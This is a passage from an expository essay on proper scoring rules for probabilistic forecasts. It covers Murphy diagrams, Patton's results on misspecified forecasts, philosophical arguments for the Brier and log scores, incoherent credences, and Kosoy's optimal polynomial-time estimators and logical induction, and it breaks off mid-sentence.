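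The distinction the agent should learn therefore depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone guarding against a rare disaster might use a threshold of 5%, at which a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and would do better with B, while A suits someone placing roughly even bets. An agent with time to learn both distinctions would have no regret under any rule, so the rules would no longer conflict.

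An evaluator who sees only outcomes also needs far more questions to identify the better predictor with the Brier score than with the log score. The gap between the predictors' average scores reaches twice its standard error after about 540 questions with the log score, but only after about 27,000 with the Brier score, because the Brier gap is tiny compared with the variation from question to question.

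### Checking all the rules at once

The two triangles are the curves of a Murphy diagram after subtracting the loss that no forecaster could avoid. Neither lies below the other everywhere, so requiring the scoring rule to be proper is not enough to determine which predictor is better.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* shows that, with real data, comparing two forecasters' curves at each probability either of them stated, and just below it, is enough to tell whether one curve is lower everywhere. This works because the difference between the curves is piecewise linear and can jump or change slope only at those probabilities. The paper applies the test to ten artificial forecasters with 21 events each, made to resemble participants in a public forecasting survey. Only three of the 45 pairs have a clear winner. In each of the other 42, which forecaster scores better depends on the choice of proper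 rule.

The result was clearer in a comparison of real forecasts covering 186 quarters up to 2014. Professional forecasters in the United States stated the probability that the economy was currently shrinking, and a simple statistical model calculated its own probabilities from interest rates. The professionals' curve was lower at every threshold. One likely reason is that they could use news from within the quarter, which the model didn't include.

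Even so, the 95% confidence bands excluded zero only at low thresholds, and a curve that is lower in one sample may not be lower in another. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) develops a formal test of whether one forecast beats another under every suitable loss.

The diagrams work because a single threshold describes every simple decision about a yes-or-no event. With three or more possible outcomes, the elementary rules don't form such a simple family, and an equivalent diagram seems unattainable. Disagreement between rules can also depend on what the forecast is meant to estimate. Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, considers forecasts of proportions in at least three categories. Two valid losses can rank the same forecasters in opposite ways when the target is the ordinary average, but if the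 target is an average based on distances in a particular curved geometry, only one loss is valid (up to scale), so the rankings cannot conflict.

### Three ways to fall short

Patton has given the most direct account of when rankings agree. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all proper rules rank two forecasters the same way if three conditions hold:

- One forecaster's information includes the other's.
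- Neither forecaster's model contains estimation error.
- Both models are correctly specified, meaning that some setting of their parameters gives the right forecast for the information used.

If any one of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the rule. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the cases with same-side errors show. But the three failures correspond to limits on what a bounded agent can observe, how much data it has and which functions it can express, and most real forecasters have all three limits.

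Patton demonstrates each failure with forecasts of an average, such as expected inflation. The losses that make it optimal to report the mean are weighted sums of threshold losses, like proper rules for probabilities, but the thresholds are levels of the quantity. Patton weights level θ by e^(aθ) and varies a. Setting a = 0 gives squared error, while positive values of a put more weight on high levels and negative values put more on low ones.

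When two forecasters have different information, the choice of rule can change which one is better. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by 1 with equal chances, plus some noise, and separately has a 5% chance of a crisis that lowers it by 5. One forecaster sees only the small movements and the other sees only the crises. The crisis forecaster has the lower mean squared error, 2.00 against 2.19, and also does better when the loss puts more weight on low levels. If the loss puts enough extra weight on high levels, the other forecaster does better.

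The choice of rule can change which predictor is best when data is limited. In one example, each month's value depends on the previous five. One forecaster estimates the effect of all five from 36 months of data, while another uses only the last two months and so has fewer numbers to estimate. The larger model has the correct structure but noisier estimates. It scores better when *a* is close to zero, and the smaller model scores better when *a* is above about 0.4 or below about −0.4.

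When forecasters use incorrect models, the choice of loss can change which one does best, even if neither has parameters to estimate. In one example, one forecaster repeats last month's value and another averages the last two months' values. Repeating the last value works better under losses close to squared error, and averaging works better under losses further from it.

Patton finds the same sensitivity when the forecasts are whole distributions. In a simulation of daily stock returns, one forecaster fits a bell curve to the last 100 days, which has the wrong shape but needs only one estimate. The other uses the raw record of those 100 days, which can take any shape but is noisy. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the bell curve scores better unless most of the weight is on large losses, where the true distribution has a long tail that the bell curve misses. Patton also finds that rankings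 of survey forecasts of US inflation change with the loss function, although none of those differences is statistically significant.

Patton concludes that anyone who asks for forecasts should announce the exact loss in advance, so that forecasters can adapt their imperfect models to it. That is good advice when there is one customer whose loss is known. For a national weather service, whose many customers have different thresholds, a Murphy diagram is more useful because it shows which forecast is best at each threshold.

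### Fitting an imperfect model

Announcing the loss matters because the rule can change the forecasts themselves as well as their ranking. When people train a model, they adjust its parameters to minimise an average loss, and if the model is wrong the best parameters depend on which loss they use. Patton gives an example that can be solved exactly. The true average of y is x², where x is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, but the forecaster can only draw a straight line. Each of the losses above has a different best line:

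| Value of a | Where the loss puts more weight | Best line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | Low levels | y = x + 0.75 |
| 0 | Nowhere (squared error) | y = 2x |
| 0.25 | High levels | y = 4x − 3 |

Each line matches the slope of the curve x² at a different point (x = 0.5, 1 or 2), so it follows the curve best near the levels that its loss emphasises. A forecaster who could fit a curve of the right shape would get the same answer from all three losses.

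Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, tested how much the choice of scoring rule matters. They fitted the same kind of model to simulated financial returns six times, using a different proper score each time. The scores were the log score, the CRPS and four censored likelihood scores, which concentrate on the lowest or highest 10% or 20% of returns. They then graded each version with all six scores on 5,000 new observations.

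When the model was correct, the choice made almost no difference. The six versions had average log losses between 1.510 and 1.518. Martin and colleagues then generated returns with much fatter tails than the model allowed, and each version did best on the score used to fit it. These are the losses for three of the versions:

| Score used for fitting | Log loss | Loss on lowest 10% | Loss on highest 10% |
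| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 2.335 | 0.568 | 0.574 |
| Lowest 10% | 2.752 | 0.520 | 0.960 |
| Highest 10% | 2.736 | 0.957 | 0.513 |

Fitting for one tail improved forecasts in that tail by about a tenth compared with fitting by the log score, but made forecasts in the other tail far worse. The gains shrank as the true tails became more like the model's. With nearly normal returns, fitting for the lowest 10% reduced the loss there only from 0.525 to 0.524.

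A third experiment kept the fat tails but fixed the model's mean at zero, and the advantage disappeared. On the lowest 10%, the version fitted to that region now had a loss of 0.565, while the version fitted to the highest 10% had a loss of 0.564. A model with a free mean can shift its whole forecast toward one tail, gaining accuracy there and losing it in the other. Fixing the mean removes this option, so the different scores lead to nearly the same model. The training rule therefore matters only if the model is both imperfect and flexible enough to trade one kind of error for another, as the agent choosing between predictors A and B could.

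Even when the best parameters depend on the rule, training with the rule used to grade the forecasts isn't always best. Patton points out that with limited data, a method that estimates slightly wrong parameters precisely can beat one that estimates the right parameters poorly.

### How fast a learner reaches the best member

The rule also affects how much data a learner needs. In *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021) study how far a learner's expected loss will be, in the worst case, above that of the best model in a family. The learner sees n examples and must then choose one model from the family. In logistic regression, for example, each model passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve to get a probability.

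If the family contains the truth, this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the log score and the quadratic (Brier) score alike. If the truth can lie even slightly outside the family, the rules come apart. Marsden and colleagues' lower bound for the log score is still proportional to 1/n once n is large, but for the quadratic score it is proportional to n^(−3/4). At those rates, cutting the excess to a tenth takes 10 times as much data under the log score and about 22 times as much under the quadratic score. (They state the quadratic result for four common model families but leave out the full verification, which they describe as tedious.)

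The difference comes from the shape of the loss as a function of the model's parameters. In logistic regression, the log loss always curves upwards, which helps the learner locate the minimum. The quadratic loss stops curving upwards when the model gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/3, and curves downwards below that. Near that point the loss is almost a straight line, so the data do little to locate the minimum, and a source that departs slightly from the model can produce many such cases.

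The log score has this advantage only with enough data. If the inputs and parameters can be large, the lower bound for logistic regression under the log score falls in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than either of the rates above, until n is exponentially large in the size of the inputs and parameters.

Both problems go away if the learner may report a weighted average of several members' forecasts instead of choosing one member. Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm gives each member a weight that falls exponentially with its past losses, and its excess loss is at most about d log n/n under either rule, where d is the number of parameters. Using a predictor from outside the benchmark class can also reduce the conflict between rules. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that one increasing function of a single weighted sum can match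 the best linear predictor under every loss in a large family. But averaging over a whole model family takes a lot of computation, possibly more than a bounded agent has, even with the efficient approximations that exist for well-behaved losses.

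## Is there a principled reason to prefer one rule?

Philosophers and statisticians have tried to settle the choice of rule by listing properties that any good measure of accuracy should have, then proving that only one rule has them all. Most of these arguments favour either the Brier score or the log score. Philosophers usually treat the score as a measure of how far someone's *credences*, or degrees of belief, are from the truth.

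Several of the arguments apply only when there are at least three possible outcomes. The Brier score is then the sum of squared errors over all outcomes, and the log score has the same definition as before.

### Symmetry and the Brier score

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proves that the Brier score is the only rule, up to scale and an added constant, that satisfies four axioms:

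- The order in which the outcomes are listed doesn't affect the score.
- Adding an outcome with zero probability doesn't affect the score.
- The rule is strictly proper.
- The divergence is the same in both directions, so reporting q when the truth is p is exactly as bad as reporting p when the truth is q.

The log score satisfies the first three axioms but not the fourth, which Selten calls neutrality. Suppose one of two theories is right and nobody knows which. Selten thinks fairness requires that the wrong theory count as equally far from the truth, whichever one it is.

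For a yes-or-no event, only the Brier score makes the divergence from p to q always equal the divergence from q to p. The two are equal only if the average threshold between p and q, weighted by the rule's weight function w, is their midpoint. This holds for every p and q only if w is constant, which gives the Brier score.

But it isn't obvious that the two errors should count equally. Saying 0% when the chance of a flood is 1% could be much worse than saying 1% when the chance is 0%. McCutcheon also argues, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, that the Brier score stops penalizing the two errors equally when questions are combined. Take two independent events with true chances of 25% and 50%. One forecaster says 50% for both, and another says 25% for both. The first is wrong only in saying 50% when the chance is 25%, and the second only in saying 25% when the chance is 50%. If the events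 are scored separately, the Brier score penalizes the two forecasters equally. If the four combinations of outcomes are scored as a single question, their Brier divergences are 0.063 and 0.078. Their log divergences are 0.131 and 0.144 whether the events are scored separately or together.

Selten also objects that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between probabilities near zero. There is rarely a good theoretical reason to give an event a probability of 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet if the event happens, the second forecast scores 11.5 nats lower than the first. A forecast of zero scores infinitely lower, which Selten thinks treats a tiny error as "an unforgivable sin".

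McCutcheon replies that the difference hardly matters on average, because the event is so rare. If its chance really is 10⁻⁵, saying 10⁻¹⁰ adds only about 0.0001 to the expected loss. McCutcheon adds that a forecaster who says zero would in theory bet against the event at any odds and go on losing. This is a fair point about averages, but a single surprise can still decide a real contest. A loss of 11.5 is about as much as a forecaster would incur by saying 50% on 17 yes-or-no questions. Someone with little computing time may also be unable to tell 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻¹⁰.

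Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew gave a geometric argument for the Brier score in 2010. They treat a set of credences as a point in space, with one coordinate for each proposition, and the truth as another point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Their central premise is that inaccuracy depends only on the straight-line distance between the two points. Together with their other conditions, this premise rules out every scoring rule except the Brier score.

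The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* objects that Leitgeb and Pettigrew give no reason for choosing straight-line distance. "City-block" distance, which adds up the differences along each coordinate, is just as symmetric and leads to absolute error instead. Under absolute error, someone who gives a credence of 1/3 to each of three exclusive possibilities loses 4/3, while someone who gives zero to all three loses only 1, even though one of them must be true. That is a good reason to reject absolute error, but Leitgeb and Pettigrew exclude it by assumption.

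### Locality and additivity

The best-known argument for the log score is *locality*, the principle that a score should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that satisfies it. Let f(x) be the loss when the outcome that occurred was given probability x. A forecaster who believes p and reports q then has an expected loss equal to the sum of pᵢf(qᵢ) over the outcomes. If honesty is optimal, moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another must not change the expected loss at q = p, so pᵢf′(pᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. With at least three outcomes, this forces xf′(x) to be constant, so f(x) is a multiple of −ln x. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for smooth functions, and McCutcheon shows that smoothness isn't needed.

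For yes-or-no questions, locality rules out nothing, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

McCutcheon defends locality with an example. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die of unknown bias. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 70%, but Amy thinks the die would have a 1/3 chance of landing on six, and Beatrice thinks 1/2. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her forecast for a die that was never rolled.

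In other cases, though, the probabilities of things that didn't happen do seem to matter. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, imagines three teachers predicting a student's grade:

| Teacher | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Emma | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Frank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The student gets a C. The log score ranks the teachers equally, and the Brier score puts Frank first, with David and Emma tied. Most people would say David did best, because he put most of his remaining probability on the grade next to the right one. If A, B and C were candidates in an election, David would have no such advantage.

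Douven tries to repair the Brier score by weighting squared errors more heavily on answers further from the truth, but proves that every rule of this kind is improper. The CRPS, described earlier, is a different kind of rule and is strictly proper. It adds up the Brier scores for cumulative events, here "B or better" and "A", and gives David 0.37, Frank 0.45 and Emma 0.61.

The log score is also *additive*. Since ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A), a forecaster gets the same total whether the evaluator scores two events together or one after the other. The Brier score lacks this property, and McCutcheon shows that the difference can change a ranking. Two forecasters predict rain in New York and Tokyo, which both treat as independent, and it rains in both cities:

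| Scoring method | Says 1/2 and 1/2 | Says 1/3 and 4/5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier, one city at a time | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brier, four combined outcomes | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Log, either way | 1.386 | 1.322 |

Additivity also saves the forecaster work. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 2⁶³ possible sets of results. Under the log score, a forecaster only has to give 63 probabilities, one for each match once its players are known. The Brier score for the whole tournament also depends on the probabilities they would have given for matches that never took place. But additivity matters much less if the evaluator fixes a list of separate questions in advance, as forecasting competitions usually do.

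### Ruling out a suspect

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis object to the Brier score because it can get worse when someone rules out a false hypothesis. In the version that Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, present, a detective knows that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder. In fact it was Tom, but the detective thinks Dick and Harry are each three times as likely. New evidence then clears Harry and says nothing about the other two, so the detective keeps the ratio between Tom and Dick the same:

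| | Tom | Dick | Harry | Brier | Log | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1.10 | 1.95 | 0.77 |
| After | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 0.68 |

The Brier score rises from (6/7)² + (3/7)² + (3/7)² = 54/49 to (3/4)² + (3/4)² = 18/16. The detective is now closer to the truth about Tom and Harry but further from it about Dick, and the squared error for Dick increases by more than the errors for Tom and Harry decrease combined.

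Starting with more suspects makes the pattern odder. If there are ten innocent suspects, and the detective thinks each is three times as likely as Tom to be guilty, the Brier score starts at 1.03. It rises to 1.05 when five are left and 1.13 when one is left, then drops to zero when the detective clears the last one.

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* that such cases are common in science. In 1887 the Michelson-Morley experiment ruled out a stationary ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The result fitted two other hypotheses equally well: that the Earth drags the ether along, and that there is no ether. If a physicist had given 48% to each ether hypothesis and 4% to the truth, that there is no ether, the result would have worsened their Brier score from 1.38 to about 1.7.

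They also want to show that the true hypothesis needn't start out improbable. In their example, the true hypothesis has a credence of 45% and two false ones have 50% and 5%, and evidence then rules out the 5% hypothesis. They report that the Brier score rises, but this comes from rounding, and with exact arithmetic it falls from 0.555 to 0.554. Their point still holds with slightly different credences of 45%, 53% and 2%, for which the score rises from 0.584 to 0.585.

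Defenders of the Brier score reply that the detective could still expect to benefit from learning about Harry. The detective's expected Brier loss was 0.61 before the evidence came in, and finding out for certain whether Harry did it would reduce this to 0.21 on average. They conclude that the detective was just unlucky. Lewis and Fallis answer that bad luck normally involves misleading evidence, such as a fair coin landing heads five times in a row, whereas the evidence about Harry was correct and didn't favour Dick over Tom.

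A second reply is to accept the Brier score's verdict. Dunn (2019), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, thinks that concentrating belief on one false hypothesis can make someone less accurate. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, notes that Fallis and Lewis measure the effect of evidence by the ratio of new credences to old ones. Park shows that the Brier score satisfies a different version of their principle, which links favourable evidence to greater accuracy.

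The log score passes the test only if the three suspects form a single question. Suppose the evaluator instead asks three yes-or-no questions (Did Tom do it? Did Dick? Did Harry?) and adds up the log losses. If Tom is guilty and a detective's credences move from 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13 to 1/7, 6/7 and 0, the total loss rises from 3.80 to 3.89. Lewis and Fallis prove that every strictly proper rule that adds up losses in this way fails the test in some case if it is continuous and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. The test therefore supports the log score only for multiple-choice questions.

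### Accepting free information

Pruss (2026), in *More on strong open-mindedness*, proposes a test that does separate the rules on yes-or-no questions. Every proper rule is "open-minded", meaning that someone scored by it never expects free information to worsen their score. The information might correct them if they are wrong or make them more confident if they are right. A rule is *strongly* open-minded if taking the information is still worthwhile when they assume that they are right.

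Suppose a detective is 90% sure that Tom is guilty. A free laboratory test has an even chance of proving it, and otherwise the detective's confidence will fall to 80%. If Tom really is guilty, the chance of proof is 5/9. These are the expected losses on the assumption that he is:

| Rule | Without the test | With the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Spherical | 0.006 | 0.013 |
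| Log | 0.105 | 0.099 |

Only the log score favours taking the test. For a score to favour such tests in general, the graph of xℓ₁(x) must never bend upwards, where ℓ₁(x) is the loss from a credence of x in something true. For the log score, this is −x ln x, which always bends downwards. For the Brier score, it is x(1 − x)², which bends upwards when x is above 2/3. A matching condition applies to false propositions. Pruss warns that he has worked out some of the proofs only in his head, but the example confirms that the Brier and spherical scores fail.

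The test is most relevant to someone deciding what other people should learn. An official who is convinced that a vaccine is safe might block a sound study in case it points the wrong way by chance, and a strongly open-minded rule never justifies that. A forecaster deciding what to find out for themselves has no reason to assume that they are already right, so ordinary open-mindedness is enough. Pruss finds that, given some smoothness, a rule can be strongly open-minded only if its losses are unbounded, and Selten objected to unbounded losses.

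### Norton's objection and the appeal to purposes

Many philosophers also use scoring rules to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. If someone's credences violate those laws, there is always another set that obeys them and has a better Brier score whatever turns out to be true. Norton (2017) objects in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that this conclusion is built into the rule. Changing the exponent in the Brier score from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 makes the proof fail.

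If we cube the errors instead of squaring them, someone who gives 1/3 to each of three possibilities, exactly one of which is true, loses 0.370. Giving 41% to each loses only 0.343 whichever is true, even though those credences add up to 123%. The general idea of being close to the truth doesn't favour squares over cubes, so in Norton's view choosing squares already assumes that credences should be probabilities.

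The usual reply is that the argument works for every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up losses over propositions, as Predd and colleagues proved in 2009, and that there are independent reasons to want strict propriety. James Joyce, for example, argues that any set of probabilities could be the true chances, and that someone who knew the chances should adopt them as credences. A good measure should therefore never rank a different set of credences at least as high as those probabilities in every case and higher in some. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek objects that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may not have chances. Norton expects every such defence to assume its conclusion somewhere, because a valid argument needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion.

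Norton does not object to using scoring rules on forecasters who already report probabilities. But a similar worry applies to the arguments for a single rule. McCutcheon points out that, given Selten's first three axioms, neutrality is equivalent to choosing the Brier score. Locality has the same relation to the log score. Someone who doesn't already favor one of these rules therefore has little reason to accept the axiom that leads to it.

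Pluralists conclude that the choice depends on what the score is for. Douven argues that even strict propriety matters more for some purposes than others, and the grades example shows that the same probabilities can deserve different scores in different settings. Levinstein reaches a similar conclusion by using the weight function to average over the decisions someone expects to face. McCutcheon disagrees and regards the log score as probably the only serious contender. This view is hard to accept for yes-or-no forecasts, where locality excludes no scoring rules. Additivity still favours the log score there, but mainly when questions build on one another.

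### Credences that don't add up

So far, the forecasters' probabilities have nearly always been *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. A person or program with limited computing power may not be able to keep its probabilities coherent. Checking a large set of related probabilities can take a lot of work, and repairing them can take more, so it would help to know whether a partial repair is worth making.

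In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel found that some ways of becoming less incoherent guarantee better accuracy, provided that the measure of incoherence suits the measure of accuracy. But less incoherent people aren't always more accurate. Someone who gives 90% to rain and 20% to no rain is incoherent, but on a rainy day has a much better Brier score than someone who gives 50% to each.

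The plain log score doesn't work here because it gives a perfect score to an agent that is certain of every possibility at once. Pettigrew's *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* fixes this by adding a penalty equal to each credence. A credence of x then loses x − ln x if the proposition is true and x if it is false. If the proposition has probability p, the expected loss is x − p ln x, which is lowest at x = p, so the rule is strictly proper. For coherent credences over a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities, the penalties add up to 1, so the ranking is the same as under the log score.

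Suppose someone gives three horses in a race 60%, 30% and 30% chances of winning, which add up to 120%. One obvious repair is to subtract the same amount from each, giving about 53%, 23% and 23%. Another is to scale them down in proportion, giving 50%, 25% and 25%.

| Rule and winner | Original | Subtract equally | Scale down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier, first horse wins | 0.340 | 0.327 | 0.375 |
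| Brier, another horse wins | 0.940 | 0.927 | 0.875 |
| Pettigrew's rule, first horse wins | 1.711 | 1.629 | 1.693 |
| Pettigrew's rule, another horse wins | 2.404 | 2.455 | 2.386 |

Subtracting the same amount from each credence improves the Brier score whichever horse wins, but worsens the score under Pettigrew's rule if the favourite loses. Scaling the credences down proportionally always improves the score under Pettigrew's rule, but worsens the Brier score if the favourite wins. Each rule has its own nearest coherent point, and only a move towards that point is sure to help here. Moving part of the way also helps, because both rules' losses are convex in the credences. A bounded agent can therefore gain from partly correcting its credences, as long as it knows which rule it is trying to satisfy.

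The agent can't reliably find the right repair by minimising its own expected loss. Norton shows that an agent that minimises its expected Brier score, treating its incoherent credences as probabilities, will always scale them down in proportion. In the horse race, that repair makes the Brier score worse if the favourite wins.

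## How do theories of computationally limited reasoning use a scoring rule?

For someone doing mental arithmetic, 22% is a reasonable probability that the licence plate number 7614829 is prime. A theory of bounded reasoning needs a standard for judging whether one such answer is better than another. Kosoy defines the right probability as the output of an efficient algorithm whose Brier score no other efficient algorithm can noticeably beat. However, the Brier score is nearly useless for very rare events. Logical induction, a theory from the same year, uses bets instead of a score. The choice of loss also matters in cryptography, where it affects how random a string looks to someone with limited computing time.

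### The best efficient estimator

Kosoy considers yes-or-no questions of every size k, such as questions about k-digit numbers, with a probability distribution over the questions of each size. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. Let f(x) be the right answer to question x, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An efficient algorithm P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if every other efficient algorithm Q satisfies

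average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k)

where ε(k) is *negligible*, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other power of this kind. Without this allowance no algorithm could qualify on hard questions, because a programmer can always add a table of right answers for small sizes without making an algorithm inefficient.

Primality can be tested exactly in polynomial time, so under this definition the optimal estimator for "is this number prime?" gives the correct answer for the licence plate rather than 22%. The theory describes the limits of polynomial-time computation, which are much looser than the limits on a person judging the plate during a walk.

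Kosoy's own example of a question that stays uncertain comes from cryptography. A *one-way function* F is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In the example, F never gives two strings the same output, x and y are random strings of k bits, and the forecaster sees F(x) and y. The forecaster must predict whether the number of places where x and y both have a 1 is odd. Only one x could have produced F(x), so a forecaster with unlimited time would know the answer and have a Brier score of 0. But the answer is a *hard-core bit*, which means that guessing it noticeably better than chance is as hard as reversing F.

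Kosoy proves that always saying 1/2, which has a Brier score of 1/4, is optimal here. Suppose some efficient Q had an average Brier score of 1/4 − δ. Someone who guessed "odd" with probability Q(x) would be wrong with a probability equal to the average of |Q(x) − f(x)|, which is at most the square root of the average squared error. Since √(1/4 − δ) is at most 1/2 − δ, they would be right at least 1/2 + δ of the time. Unless δ is negligible, this contradicts the assumption that the bit is hard to guess.

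This example does not depend on the choice of the Brier score. If Q gives the right answer a probability of r, its log loss is at least ln 2 + 1 − 2r. An average log loss of ln 2 − δ therefore requires an average r of at least 1/2 + δ/2, so the same guessing strategy would beat chance.

### Errors that no efficient test can find

An optimal estimator makes errors, but no efficient algorithm can predict their direction. Let S(x) be the output, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, of an efficient test that may use both the question x and the estimate P(x). Kosoy's *orthogonality* condition requires the average of (P(x) − f(x))S(x) to be close to zero for every such test.

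To see why, call this average c and suppose it is positive. Changing the estimate from P to P − cS changes the average squared error by

−2c × c + c² × (average of S²) ≤ −c²

The new estimator is efficient too, so if P is optimal, c² can be at most ε and c at most √ε. (The new estimator needs a rough value of c for each size k. Kosoy provides for this by giving algorithms a short *advice string*, which may depend on the size but not on the question.)

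The argument also works in reverse. For any efficient Q,

average of (Q − f)² = average of (P − f)² + average of (Q − P)² + 2 × average of (Q − P)(P − f)

If P satisfies the orthogonality condition, the last term is close to zero because Q − P is an efficient test. Q therefore can't do noticeably better than P, and can match it only if the two nearly always give similar estimates. So it is reasonable to speak of *the* probability of an answer for an efficient reasoner.

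Calibration follows from one test, in which S is 1 when P's estimate is between 70% and 80%, and 0 otherwise. If a share α of all questions get such estimates, the frequency of "yes" among those questions must be between 70% and 80%, give or take √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, that margin is one percentage point if α is 100%, and ten points if α is 1%.

Orthogonality is much stronger than calibration, though. The calibrated forecaster who said 30% every day would fail it if some efficient test could pick out the wetter days. It also makes P nearly unbeatable under many other proper rules, because of an identity that the next section explains.

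Optimal estimates also obey versions of the usual laws of probability. For example, if two answers can't both be right, adding their estimates gives a good estimate of the probability that one or the other is right, because the sum of two errors that no test can detect is also undetectable.

### Weights, advice and existence

Suppose some questions matter more than others, and an efficient algorithm can compute a bounded weight W(x) for each question x. Kosoy shows that P still minimises the weighted squared error, up to a small allowance. If a rival did better on the questions with weights above some level, an algorithm could beat P overall by using the rival's answers for those questions and P's for the rest. Unlike the nine-fold penalty for storms in an earlier section, these weights depend on the question and not on the answer, so forecasters have no reason to distort their forecasts.

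The guarantee weakens when the important questions are rare. If W is 1 for one question in a thousand and 0 for the rest, the allowance for error on the important questions is a thousand times as large.

Optimal estimators need not exist if algorithms get no advice. Suppose that all questions of the same size have the same answer, and that no efficient algorithm can work out which sizes have the answer "yes". At every size, either the algorithm that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is exactly right. An optimal estimator would therefore have to be almost perfect at every large size, which is impossible by assumption.

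With advice strings whose length grows like log k, every problem has an optimal estimator, at least under a looser standard for which errors count as small. The advice for each size and time limit is the best short program that runs within the limit. Finding that program might take an enormous amount of computation or be impossible, so Kosoy suggests thinking of advice as slow preparation for fast answers. The construction works under the looser standard because squared error can't go below zero, so it can't keep falling by a large amount each time the time limit is raised to a fixed power.

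A more practical version works for problems where an efficient algorithm can generate random questions together with their answers. The hard-core bit is one of these, since anyone who picks x first can compute both F(x) and the answer. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on a sample of solved questions. It picks the one with the lowest squared error, the same scoring rule used in the definition, and runs it on the new question.

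### Is squared error the only choice?

Kosoy's theory also covers questions whose answers are numbers rather than yes or no, where the estimate serves as an expected value. Kosoy gives this as the reason for using squared error, saying that it is the only scoring rule that is proper for arbitrary expected values, not just probabilities.

That claim is too strong. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviews a theorem that Savage proved in 1971. If x is the estimate and y the true value, then under mild conditions reporting the mean is optimal for exactly the losses of the form

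S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function. These are the *Bregman* losses. Squared error comes from φ(x) = x², but φ(x) = x⁴ gives 3x⁴ − 4x³y + y⁴, whose expected value is also lowest when x is the mean of y. Patton's losses for inflation forecasts belong to the same family.

Even the log score works if the answers are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which is possible for any bounded quantity. The loss for a prediction x and an answer y is then −y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x). This is linear in y, so its expected value depends only on the mean of y, and it is lowest when x equals that mean. Every proper rule for yes-or-no events extends in the same way. Kosoy's definition requires bounded answers, so propriety alone is no reason to prefer squared error there.

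Squared error is also, up to scale, the only Bregman loss that depends on the error y − x alone, and the only symmetric one, a property Selten used in his argument for the Brier score. It makes the algebra above very simple, because an optimal estimator is then the closest function to the truth among those that efficient algorithms can compute.

One drawback is that an optimal estimator can assign probability 1 to "yes" when the answer is no, as long as this happens on a negligible share of questions. A log score would prevent this by imposing an infinite penalty for even one such error. Kosoy mentions this option in a footnote but sets it aside because it creates other difficulties.

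### Betting instead of scoring

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar kind of uncertainty without a scoring rule or a distribution over questions. Its reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and revises these probabilities each day while a slow process proves theorems one after another. Each probability is also the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so at 10% anyone can buy or sell a share for 10 cents.

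A classic argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money for certain. Spotting every inconsistency would take unlimited computation, so Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement to cover only bets that an efficient algorithm can find. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices, and call the reasoner a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while keeping its possible losses below a fixed limit. They also construct an algorithm that meets this requirement.

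Several kinds of accuracy follow from this. If the reasoner kept pricing a recognisable type of sentence at 30 cents when 80% of them were true, a trader could repeatedly buy one share and wait for a proof or disproof, making an average of 50 cents each time. The prices must therefore be calibrated in the long run. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. The prices also become consistent with logic in the limit, and they often reflect patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them.

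The criterion even implies something about the Brier score. Suppose the price is P, a rival forecaster says Q, and a trader buys Q − P shares (selling if this is negative). If y is 1 when the sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the trader's profit is

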